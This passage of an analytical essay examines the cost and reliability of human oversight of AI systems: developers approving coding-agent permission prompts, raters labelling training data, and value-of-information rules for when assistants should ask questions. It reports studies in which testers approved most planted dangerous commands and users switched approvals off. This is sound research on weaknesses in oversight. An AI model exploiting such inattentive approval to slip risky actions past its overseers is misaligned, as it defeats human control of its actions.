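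A small example shows how the rationing works. Suppose a yes-or-no question starts at even odds, a right answer is worth v more to the person than a wrong one, and attention costs λ per bit. (One bit is the information in a fair coin toss.) If the person thinks until they have probability p of being right, they have processed 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is their remaining uncertainty. They choose p to maximise:

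p × v − λ × (1 − H(p))

A person should stop thinking when the odds of being right, p / (1 − p), reach 2^(v/λ), where v is the value of a right answer and λ is the effort of gaining one bit of information. If a right answer is worth twice the effort of gaining a bit, they should stop at odds of 4 to 1, which is 80% accuracy. If each bit then takes twice as much effort, they should stop at 2 to 1, or 67%. The errors that remain result from a sensible decision about how hard to think.

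The formula also implies that a person should answer without reading the question if they are already as sure of the answer as they aim to be, for example 80% sure with a target of 80%. So rational inattention predicts that care will stay level through a long run of queries if the stakes, the effort a given amount of thinking takes, and the person's expectations stay the same. Care will drop if the person learns that the answer is nearly always yes, and it should recover if the answers become less predictable.

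When a mistaken yes would do much more harm than a mistaken no, the formula implies that people should keep looking even at far higher levels of confidence. But it probably underestimates the effort this takes. Somebody who wants to catch one dangerous command in a thousand has to read all thousand, and the formula assigns very little effort to reading the 999 safe ones because they reveal almost nothing new.

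The two accounts fit together quite well, since the value of the work a person puts aside could determine the cost of attention. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they gave up on reviewing permission requests because of time pressure, information overload or fatigue. Kurzban's account explains time pressure well, and rational inattention explains overload. Fatigue is harder for either to explain, at least if people mean that they wear out even when nothing else needs their attention. Both accounts suggest why answers might get worse as the number of queries grows, but whether that happens is a separate question.

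### The price in money

Raters' time is the easiest to price because the developer buys it directly. Payments for research surveys give a rough idea of the rates. Wu and colleagues offered $6 for a questionnaire they expected to take 20 to 30 minutes, which comes to $12 to $18 an hour, or 3 to 5 cents for ten seconds. The price of a usable answer also includes screening. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate, hurried and suspicious ones.

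Expert review costs more. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), human oversight makes up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an agent that does a customer service task for a bank. Tokens, the text that the model processes and produces, make up 20% to 25%. The oversight share would rise if models became cheaper, even if the reviewing stayed the same. The figures are also specific to banking, where risk experts do much of the checking. McKinsey notes that tasks such as writing code have much higher token costs.

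McKinsey's other figures allow an estimate of what one review costs. It expects experts to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. In one example, a conversational agent handles 2,500 new customers a year for $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling that number adds about $5,000, or $2 per extra customer. If 70% to 75% of the added cost pays for oversight, oversight costs about $1.40 to $1.50 per customer. With one run per customer and 10% to 20% of runs reviewed, each review would cost roughly $7 to $15. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it combines figures from different examples and McKinsey doesn't give the hours or wages behind them. Still, at that price a review costs at least a hundred times as much as ten seconds of a survey participant's time.

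### A hundred short queries a day

A hundred queries a day is a plausible load for a developer who approves an agent's actions by hand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says approval prompts require "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day. The company was arguing for an automatic check that replaces most of these prompts, so it had a reason to stress the burden. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also describes users who turn approvals off to avoid hundreds of prompts in one session.

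If each query takes ten seconds to read and answer, a hundred queries a day take about 17 minutes. If the developer's time is worth $60 an hour, that costs $17 a day. The interruption cost depends on how much time the developer loses each time they leave their work and return to it. The experiments don't provide a reliable figure for this, so the table uses 15 seconds and one minute.

| Time lost per interruption | 100 separate queries | Ten batches of ten |
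|---|---|---|
| None | 17 minutes ($17) | 17 minutes ($17) |
| 15 seconds | 42 minutes ($42) | 19 minutes ($19) |
| 60 seconds | 117 minutes ($117) | 27 minutes ($27) |

At a minute per interruption, switching back and forth takes six times as long as answering. Batching the questions saves most of that time, though the agents may have to wait for their answers. Without batching, a question arrives about every five minutes of an eight-hour day. If the developer behaves like the people in Mark's experiment, they may lose no time and feel more stress instead, which the table doesn't include.

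A few hard questions can also raise the estimate substantially. If five of the hundred need five minutes of reading each, those five take 25 minutes, more than the 16 minutes the other 95 take together.

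## Do answers get worse as questions mount up?

A developer who answers a hundred questions a day may think less about the last one than the first. If so, the later questions take just as much of the developer's time but get worse answers.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on this with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered approval prompts as they went. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. (The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.)

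The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Their catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic wanted as a replacement blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall figure, because each tester saw only one planted command and the two percentages therefore come from different people. Testers who approve everything immediately reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read, so the late group may have contained more people who were careless from the start. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, which could have lowered both figures. Anthropic was also using the result to argue for its automated check.

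Even at face value, the fall explains few of the failures. The testers missed 910 commands. If they had caught 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179, which is 36 more than they did. They were already missing most commands before they had time to get tired.

### What approval rates show

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93% in March 2026.

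A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 97 commands in 100 if 97 were fine. The rise from 93% may also have little to do with attention. Newer models may propose fewer bad commands, and many users have changed which prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts switched off. Users who skip prompts sometimes regret it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports of file problems involved a user who had turned on automatic approval.

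Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Greater care doesn't explain the whole gap, since a plan gives people more to disagree with, and a rejection may only mean "do it another way". Plans also contain more information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. Still, the 39% rejection rate suggests that people who approve commands with little thought are willing to answer a different sort of question carefully.

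Developers' own accounts suggest the same. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permission requests. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approved by default. Nearly half believed they read requests carefully, though they may overestimate their care, given how Anthropic's testers did.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

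### Raters and annotators

When people label training data, a loss of care can show up as falling agreement between them. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral, in seven batches over about ten weeks. Agreement among the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labels would give.

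Runs of identical labels also grew longer, most consistently for two of the students. The average run was 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the practice round and 1.7 to 1.9 near the end. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as a sign of labelling on autopilot, but careful work can produce runs like these too. If tweets arrive in random order and pᵢ is the share that deserves label i, the average run of correct labels has length:

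1 / (1 − Σpᵢ²)

The final dataset was 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. In random order, those proportions would give runs of the same answer averaging 1.6 in length. A batch that happened to be 60% neutral, 33% negative and 7% positive would average 1.9 without any lapse of attention.

The drop in agreement is harder to dismiss, though its cause is unclear. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, their agreement was 0.98. When their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Labels in the later batches were more spread out in time, probably because those batches coincided with tests and exam preparation. Students who labelled a tweet within the same minute may also have been sitting together and comparing notes, although they were supposed to work independently, and that would have inflated the early agreement. Speed doesn't explain the drop,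 because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high. The study didn't measure how tired the students were, and it had no independent record of the right labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, raise a different worry, about the comparisons that developers use to train models. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading distressing material, may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They propose an audit to look for this, but they report no measurements of raters, and their numbers are illustrative.

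Suppose 20% of the comparisons come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to pick the validating answer. The validating answer's overall share then rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Collecting more comparisons won't remove this shift, because the errors all favor the validating answer. Training can also enlarge it. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model, the rise from 50% to 53% multiplies the odds of the validating answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original one. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple.

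Raters who work under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If raters work in groups of 200 and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has published the real correlation for this kind of work. The proposal's most direct prediction is that raters prefer validating answers more strongly as their total exposure grows. Testing this would require records that only AI companies and their vendors hold. Even if the prediction is correct, what the raters had to read may matter more than how many questions they answered.

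### Long series without much decline

This problem matters in practice to political scientists because they often ask survey respondents to make the same kind of choice many times. In *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments*, Bansak and colleagues (2018) showed people 30 pairs of imaginary candidates for US president, well above the usual number, and asked which of each pair they preferred. The candidates differed in 4 to 20 features, always including party and education. The main sample was 4,921 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. A further 1,613 people from a survey company gave similar results.

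If people stop reading and choose at random, the candidates' features will have less effect on their choices. The table shows how much each feature changed the choices, in percentage points.

| | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 30th choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 26.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| Education | 18.6 | 15.2 | 14.0 |

Most of the decline came immediately after the first choice, which is too soon for fatigue. If a growing share of people had answered at random, the effects would have shrunk in proportion. The fall from the second choice to the thirtieth therefore corresponds to about 2% more random answers when estimated from the effect of party, and 8% when estimated from the effect of education. Both are within the margin of error. The effects of other features, such as age and policy positions, also held up, so the effect of party probably didn't stay high just because tired respondents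 looked only at party to save effort.

These were experienced, paid survey-takers choosing between familiar things, and 30 choices is still fewer than a busy coding agent may ask for in a morning. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) studied work with longer hours and higher stakes, using 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. For each call, the nurse rates how urgently the caller needs to see somebody in person. Before they had the data, Andersson and colleagues registered their predictions that tired nurses would fall back on the rating they usually gave for that kind of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent to be safe.

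The main tests used only the small part of the data that allowed a fair comparison. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just arrived. The morning nurses had worked 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls on average, while the afternoon nurses had worked 0.6 hours and handled about 4. Across 9,648 such calls, the two groups made very similar decisions. A second comparison, of up to 3,794 calls just before and just after a break, also found no sign of fatigue.

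Andersson and colleagues calculated that the results were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the effect they predicted. That ratio is less decisive than it sounds, because the calculation allowed for absurdly large effects, which counts against the fatigue hypothesis whenever the true effect is small. The estimates are a better guide. The morning nurses' urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.10. A small effect is therefore possible, but an effect of 0.2, which the study was designed to detect, is very unlikely.

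The study measured the pattern of the nurses' decisions, not whether they were right. A tired nurse could make more mistakes in both directions without changing the average. Software also guided the nurses through each caller's symptoms, which may have kept their decisions steady.

*Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) found the opposite on a similar helpline in Scotland. The nurses' most cautious option was to refer the caller to another health professional the same day. In about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses, the odds of such a referral rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, and by 49% on average from just after one break to just before the next. A caller with a 50% chance of referral just after a break would have about a 60% chance just before the next. The nurses' total workload since the start of the shift made no significant difference.

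The reason two such similar studies disagree is unclear. The Scottish one was observational and had no equivalent of the shared afternoon queue. Perhaps its nurses put off their breaks during busy spells, when callers were also sicker. The mix of callers may also explain a pattern in the Swedish data, where nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. That rise looks like fatigue, but different complaints come in at different hours, as Andersson and colleagues show in their supplement.

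The wider literature is just as divided. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Decision fatigue had a significant effect in 45% of the cases that tested for it, far more than chance alone would produce. But researchers defined decision fatigue inconsistently, and anyone who can choose among many definitions after seeing the data has a good chance of finding one that gives a significant result. Outside medicine, *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts were less accurate when they issued many in a day, though companies may also be harder to predict on those days.

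Andersson's study deserves more weight than most of these because it fixed its predictions in advance and compared nurses taking calls from the same queue. It makes a large, general decline over a working day look unlikely, but it provides little evidence about approval prompts, which differ from medical calls in important ways.

### Depletion, habituation and satisficing

The best-known explanation for worsening answers is *depletion*, the idea that effort uses up a limited resource. Psychologists studied a version called ego depletion, in which using self-control on one task leaves people with less for the next. An early pooled analysis found a fairly large effect of 0.62 standard deviations. However, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, acknowledge that the effect was close to zero after another team corrected for bias in the published studies.

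*A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016) reports an experiment that 23 laboratories each ran, with 2,141 participants in total. Participants did an easy or a hard version of a task that involved spotting the letter "e", and then a test that required them to ignore distracting information (described in Drummond and Philipp, 2017, *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*). Those who had done the hard version did worse on the test by only 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

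Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects that the letter task may not have depleted anybody. In the original version, people formed a habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to resist it, but the replication left out the habit-forming step. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that a later multi-site test didn't settle the question either. The experiments were also much shorter than a day of answering prompts. Depletion may well exist in some form, but there is little reason to assume it to explain why somebody approves a bad command.

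*Habituation* means that people respond less to something after meeting it many times without consequence. A person can habituate to approval prompts without being tired. Suppose a developer starts with no idea how often commands are dangerous and then sees n safe ones in a row. By a standard rule of probability, they should estimate a 1 / (n + 2) chance that the next one is dangerous, which is 2% after 50 prompts and 0.2% after 500. Rational inattention predicts that people will take less care in this situation.

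*Satisficing* is giving an answer that is good enough to move on, with less thought than the question needs. People may satisfice from the first question if they doubt their answer will change anything.

| | Depletion | Habituation | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lowers care | Effort already spent | Many similar, harmless prompts | Doubt that the answer matters |
| Effect of a rest | Care recovers | Partial recovery at most | None |
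| Effect of an unfamiliar prompt | None | Care recovers | None, unless more seems to be at stake |

Habituation fits the contrast between the studies better than depletion does. The Swedish nurses gave 16% of rated calls the highest urgency, 32% the lowest and the rest a level in between, so no single answer was nearly always right. That was also true of the imaginary candidates, and in both cases people kept making distinctions through long series. The catch rate fell for approval prompts, where one answer is right almost every time. Habituation would also help to explain why users push back on plans, which look different from the usual commands. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 64% of practitioners said they looked more closely when a request was unexpected. Earlier research on privacy notices, reviewed in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), found that people accept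 consent boxes by habit when they look like familiar boilerplate.

However, the planted commands were also unusual, and most testers approved them anyway. They may have stopped reading closely enough to notice, since a dangerous command in a standard prompt looks much like a safe one unless somebody reads it.

Habituation within the session can't explain why testers missed 83% of the commands early on. They may have brought the habit from other software. Satisficing is at least as plausible, since they were being paid to finish a coding study in which their responses to the prompts seemed to have no consequences. The Setswana annotators might also have satisficed once their exams became more pressing.

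But satisficing doesn't explain everything either. If people took more care when more was at stake, developers of safety-critical systems should read prompts more closely than other developers. In Wu and colleagues' survey, they instead reported approving without close review more often for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents also reported this more than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Both groups may use agents more and so have had more time to habituate, but the difference linked to knowing of a problem remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

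Habituation probably explains most of the decline in testers' care over approval prompts, and satisficing probably explains much of why their care was low to begin with. Three changes to Anthropic's experiment would test this. The experimenters could give half the testers a rest just before the planted command to see whether depletion matters. They could also plant several obvious dangers earlier in the session, which would make a "yes" less automatic and should improve the catch rate if habituation is to blame. To test for satisficing, they could let an approved command visibly wreck the tester's work.

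### When more answers teach less

A drop in accuracy does more damage to the information in an answer than one might expect. Suppose a yes-or-no question about a preference starts at even odds and the person answers correctly with probability p. The information gain, in bits, is:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

An answer provides 0.53 bits of information at 90% accuracy, 0.28 at 80%, and 0.03 at 60%. A drop in accuracy from 90% to 60% therefore removes about 95% of the information.

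Suppose that each question is about a separate preference, that people skim every question when the list is long, and that accuracy drops by ten percentage points each time the list doubles. The ten-point figure is invented to illustrate what can happen.

| Questions | Accuracy | Bits per answer | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.53 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 80% | 0.28 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 70% | 0.12 | 4.7 |
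| 80 | 60% | 0.03 | 2.3 |

The system learns less than half as much from a person who answers 80 questions as from a person who answers 20.

The total falls here because the long list makes every answer less accurate, including the early ones. If the first 20 answers stay at 80% accuracy and only the next 60 drop to 60%, the total still rises, from 5.6 to 7.3 bits. The 60 extra questions would then add less than a third as much as the first 20.

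Even then, the later answers can make the system less accurate if it gives them the same weight as the earlier, more reliable ones. Suppose a developer sends one comparison to five fresh raters who are each right 80% of the time. Their majority answer is right 94% of the time. If the developer adds ten raters at the end of a long session who are each right only 55% of the time, and counts all fifteen votes equally, the majority's accuracy drops to 87%.

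Answers to approval prompts lose information in the same way. Ordinary users reject about 3% of prompts. If people reject safe commands at roughly that rate, a dangerous command was nearly six times as likely as a safe one to be rejected early in a session (17% against 3%), but less than twice as likely after 50 prompts (5% against 3%). The share of dangerous commands rejected fell by a factor of only about three and a half, but if 1 command in 100 is dangerous, the information in each answer fell by a factor of almost 30.

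A developer who suspects that late answers are worse can give them less weight, but needs to estimate how much worse they are. Adding a few comparisons with an obvious right answer at the start and end of each session would provide that estimate, though people would have a few more questions to answer.

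## When is the next question not worth asking?

The bits in the previous section measure how much a system learns from an answer. They don't show whether the answer was worth the person's time, because a system can learn something from an answer and then do what it would have done anyway.

Suppose an action is worth +10 to the person if they want it and −10 if they don't, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the system assigns a 70% probability to the person wanting the action, acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 on average.

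If the system asks first and the answer is always right, it acts only when the person wants it to, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The answer adds 3. Now suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time. The system will get a "yes" 62% of the time. The probability that the person wants it to act is then 90%, and acting is worth about 8.1. It will get a "no" 38% of the time, which lowers that probability to 37%, so it should do nothing. Asking is worth 0.62 × 8.1, or about 5, so this answer adds 1.

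The amount an answer adds is its *value of information*: the expected improvement in the system's decision, before subtracting the query cost. If b is the system's belief and V(b) is the expected benefit of the best action under that belief, then:

value of information = Σ P(i) × V(bᵢ) − V(b)

Here i runs through the possible answers, P(i) is the probability of each answer, and bᵢ is the belief after hearing it. *Information gain* is the expected fall in the system's uncertainty, so its formula has uncertainty H where the other has benefit V:

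information gain = H(b) − Σ P(i) × H(bᵢ)

H(b) is −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), summed over each thing θ the person might want. The two measures can give different results, as the table shows for beliefs of 70% and 98%.

| Belief that the person wants the action | Accuracy of the answer | Information gain (bits) | Value of information | Value per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100% | 0.88 | 3 | 3.4 |
| 70% | 80% | 0.24 | 1 | 4.2 |
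| 98% | 100% | 0.14 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 98% | 80% | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, even a "no" lowers the system's belief only from 98% to 92%, and at 92% it should still act. The answer provides 0.02 bits of information but can't change the decision, so it is worth nothing.

In this example, either kind of mistake means a loss of 10 for the person, so an answer is worth 10 × (accuracy − confidence), where confidence is the probability the system gives to the more likely possibility. The answer is worth nothing if the system is already more confident than the answer is accurate. Raising the loss from 10 to 1,000 would multiply all the values by 100 and leave the bits unchanged.

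A fact can matter a great deal to a person and still not be worth asking about, because knowing it may not change the best plan. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which a person knows facts missing from the records, and a solver calculates how much each fact matters to the plan. One task is to blend sweets for the highest profit. A change in the price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so there is no point in asking about it. A change in the price of maltose does change the best blend, so a question about it can be worth asking.

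### The stopping rule

The stopping rule for a system with several possible queries is to ask the one with the highest net value (value of information minus cost), and to act when no query's net value is positive.

Suppose the system with a 70% belief can ask a quick question, which costs 0.3 and gets the right answer 80% of the time, or show the person a detailed preview, which costs 2.5 and always gets the right answer. The quick question adds 1, for a net value of 0.7, and the preview adds 3, for a net value of 0.5, so the system asks the quick question. If the person says "yes", the belief rises to 90%. The preview would then add only about 1, which is less than its cost, so the system acts without showing it. If the person says "no", the belief falls to 37%. The preview would then add 3.7, for a net value of 1.2, so the system shows it.

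The confidence at which a system should stop asking depends on the cost of a question, the cost of a mistake, and the accuracy of the answers. If a question costs 0.5, a mistake costs 10, and answers are always right, the system should ask until it is 95% confident. If a mistake costs 100, it should ask until it is 99.5% confident, and if a mistake costs only 1, it should never ask. If a mistake costs 10 but answers are right only 80% of the time, it should stop asking at 75% confidence.

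### Paying for questions in bits

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, use a version of the rule that subtracts the query cost from the information gain. Their robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. It picks the query with the highest information gain minus cost, and stops when even the highest is negative. (They also prefer information gain because it favours questions that people can answer easily.)

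This version makes sense when a robot is learning someone's tastes for later use. The decisions it will face aren't yet known, so it can't calculate how much an answer would help with any of them.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that it is optimal to stop asking once the best available query has a cost greater than the value of the information it is expected to provide. The proof relies on the overlap between answers, which means that, on average, a query provides no more information after other answers than it would have at the start. If the best query is not worth its cost now, a series of ten queries cannot be worth its total cost either.

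That reasoning works when the robot fixes the number of questions in advance. The theorem can fail if the robot instead decides after each answer whether to continue. For the system that is 98% sure and gets answers that are right 80% of the time, one answer yields 0.023 bits, so the rule is to stop if each query costs 0.03 bits. However, there is a 21% chance that the person would say "no", which would make the system less sure, and a second, independent answer would then yield 0.082 bits. Asking once, and again only after a "no", yields 0.041 bits on average for an average cost of 0.036. The benefit is tiny, so the rule remains a sensible approximation, but it isn't exactly optimal.

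The proof also assumes that earlier questions don't make later ones cheaper. They often do, because several questions can share one interruption.

Setting the cost is harder in practice. A developer can at least try to compare ten seconds of a traveller's time with the price of a bad flight. It is much less clear how many bits those ten seconds are worth, and the last column of the table above shows that the value of a bit varies even within one small example.

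To set a cost for their experiments, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 users and noted when the robot's estimate of each user's tastes had nearly stopped improving. For each user, they calculated the cost that would make the robot stop asking at that point, then tested the average on 100 new simulated users. The robot's total information gain minus cost was close to the highest possible. But this cost is based on when learning levels off, so a robot using it would ask a busy person as many questions as someone with time to spare.

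### An algorithm for language models

Dong and colleagues use the value of information itself. Their method gets all the numbers it needs from a language model while the conversation is going on. In each round, the model goes through these steps:

1. It writes a few closed questions, with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers.
2. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want, and finds the action with the highest expected benefit.
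3. For each question, it predicts how a user with each possible preference would reply. This gives the probability of each answer.
4. For each possible answer, it adds the imagined reply to the conversation, estimates the user's preferences again, and works out how good the best action would then be.
5. It averages those results over the answers, then subtracts the benefit of acting now and the cost of the question.
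6. It asks the question with the highest result if that is above zero. Otherwise it acts.

In the earlier example with answers that are right 80% of the time, step 2 gives 4, step 4 gives 8.1 after a "yes" and 0 after a "no", and step 5 gives 1 minus the cost. The system also has a maximum number of questions, after which it acts regardless.

Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both models from 2025, on four tasks.

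| Task | What the system chooses | Score for a perfect choice |
|---|---|---|
| Animal guessing | One of 100 animals | 1 |
| Medical diagnosis | One of 15 diseases | 10 |
| Flight choice | One of three flights | Depends on the traveller's preferences |
| Online shopping | A product, after a request with details removed | 1 |

They compared it with four simpler policies: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. They tried several numbers of questions and several thresholds, and used the best for comparison.

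The new method reportedly matched or beat the best of these policies in 18 of 20 conditions. In the flight task with GPT-4.1, at a cost of 0.01 per question, it scored 0.35 after an average of 1.5 questions. The best policy with a fixed number of questions asked three and scored 0.32. The largest gain was 1.36 points, from 3.65 to 5.01, on a combined score equivalent to the total for ten animal games plus one diagnosis.

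The method did worse when the penalty per question was high. On the same combined score with Gemini, it lost 1.38 to 2.28 at a penalty of 0.10 per question. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. This may be because the method picks the highest of several rough estimates, which is likely to be too high. The published results also include a few narrow losses, such as 14.14 against 14.40 for a policy that asks a large fixed number of questions, so the count of 18 presumably includes near-ties as matches.

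Two conversations show how the stakes affect the number of questions the method asks. In an animal guessing game, it stopped after eight questions with only 55% confidence and correctly guessed an alpaca. A policy that stops at 90% confidence would have continued to question 17. In a medical case, that policy would have stopped after nine questions with a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. The method's estimate of the value of another question was still 0.70, because a wrong diagnosis was penalized ten times as heavily as a wrong animal. It continued to question 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. Dong and colleagues chose these conversations as illustrations, so the examples don't show how often extra questions help.

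They report no tests with live users. The medical games used records of real conversations between doctors and patients, so no patient was waiting for a diagnosis or getting tired of the questions during the tests.

### Acting first and letting the person object

Dong's method assumes that the conversation ends once the system acts. But many mistakes are easy to fix, and when they are, the system can act and see whether the person objects.

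Suppose the person always notices an unwanted action and can undo it completely with effort k. If the system is 70% confident that the person wants the action, acting first is worth 7 − 0.3k, because the person needs to correct the system 30% of the time. Asking a question with a reliable answer is worth 7 − c, because the person bears the query cost c every time. Acting first is better whenever 0.3k is less than c, which is true even if a correction takes three times as much effort as an answer. If the action can't be undone, the person loses 10 instead of k, and acting first is worth 4 again.

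Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built this comparison into an assistant called REVOIR, described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. It uses a language model to generate several guesses about what the user wants, and scores how well each fits the conversation. For each guess, it simulates how the user would answer a question and how they would correct a premature answer. It asks only if asking has a higher expected value than answering immediately, after costs.

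In one set of experiments, a language model simulated a user who asked ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. The simulated user had access to the intended version, and another language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. REVOIR does not penalize messages up to a certain length, and the table includes the shortest and longest limits.

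| Policy | Questions, if the answer is final | Score | Questions plus corrections, if the user can object | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, short allowance | 1.9 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| REVOIR, long allowance | 5.6 | 0.55 | 3.9 | 0.56 |
| Information gain minus cost, long allowance | 9.1 | 0.54 | 10.2 | 0.56 |
| Ask until uncertainty is low | 3.9 | 0.52 | 11.9 | 0.54 |
| Model decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.54 | 5.1 | 0.57 |
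| Never ask | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |

The policies that ask questions differ far more in how much they demand of the user than in the quality of their answers. With the long allowance, REVOIR asked 2.6 questions instead of 5.6 when the user could object, and the user made 1.3 corrections. The version that used information gain kept asking, because a question that makes the system more certain about the user's preferences scores well on that measure even if the final answer stays the same. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the value of information reduces to information gain when the system's only goal is to be certain.

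An AI system can sometimes save the user effort by answering every interpretation of an ambiguous request instead of asking which one they meant. In the experiment with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model often got the best scores without asking anything, because it listed the Santa from every version. The scoring didn't penalise long answers, and reading five names takes less effort than answering a question. This approach doesn't work for tasks like booking flights.

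Their other experiments used a simulated kitchen, where an assistant had to cook for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. When given a few other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. An assistant that always asked scored about six percentage points lower. Another, specially trained by the task's creators, satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences as the assistant that always asked, but asked one-eleventh as many questions.

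All the users in these experiments were simulated, which matters most for the idea of relying on corrections. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 of the conversations. The readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of them about whether the last answer was good enough, but would have rejected only 8 of the 18 answers that the simulated user rejected. Real users may therefore object less often than REVOIR predicts, partly because they accept answers that aren't quite what they meant.

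Real corrections may also be less informative than simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the person in charge of a plan and respond to an agent's proposals. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. The researchers told participants to answer only questions about specific things, which may have made them terser than usual. Still, a reply like "no, that's wrong" is enough to undo a purchase but gives the assistant little information about what to buy instead.

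### Questions that are only worth asking together

Both methods assume that the system will ask one question and then act, so they don't account for the possibility that the answer would make a further question worthwhile.

In the earlier example, the system has a 98% belief and gets answers that are right 80% of the time. One "no" lowers the belief to 92%, a second to 75%, and a third to 43%, at which point the system should do nothing. Three answers together can therefore change the action, although one or two can't. But the chance of three "no" answers in a row is only 1.8%, and avoiding the action at that point saves 1.3 on average, so the plan is worth 0.018 × 1.3, or about 0.024, before costs. If the system stops at the first "yes", it asks 1.26 questions on average, so the plan is worthwhile only if each question costs less than 0.019. Looking only one question ahead wrongly rules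 out asking when questions cost less than that, but the person loses almost nothing as a result.

The mistake can be much more serious when the value of one answer depends on another. Suppose an assistant can book two colleagues on the same flight, which is worth +10 if they want to leave at the same time of day and −10 if they don't. Each is equally likely to prefer the morning or the evening. Learning one person's preference leaves the chance of a match at 50%, so either question alone is worth 0. Learning both is worth 5. If the burden of answering each question is 1, the assistant should ask both and gain 3, but a system that looks only one question ahead will never ask the first. *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition* (2017) has a similar example, in which a learner that looks one step ahead never finds out what it needs to know, however long it goes on.

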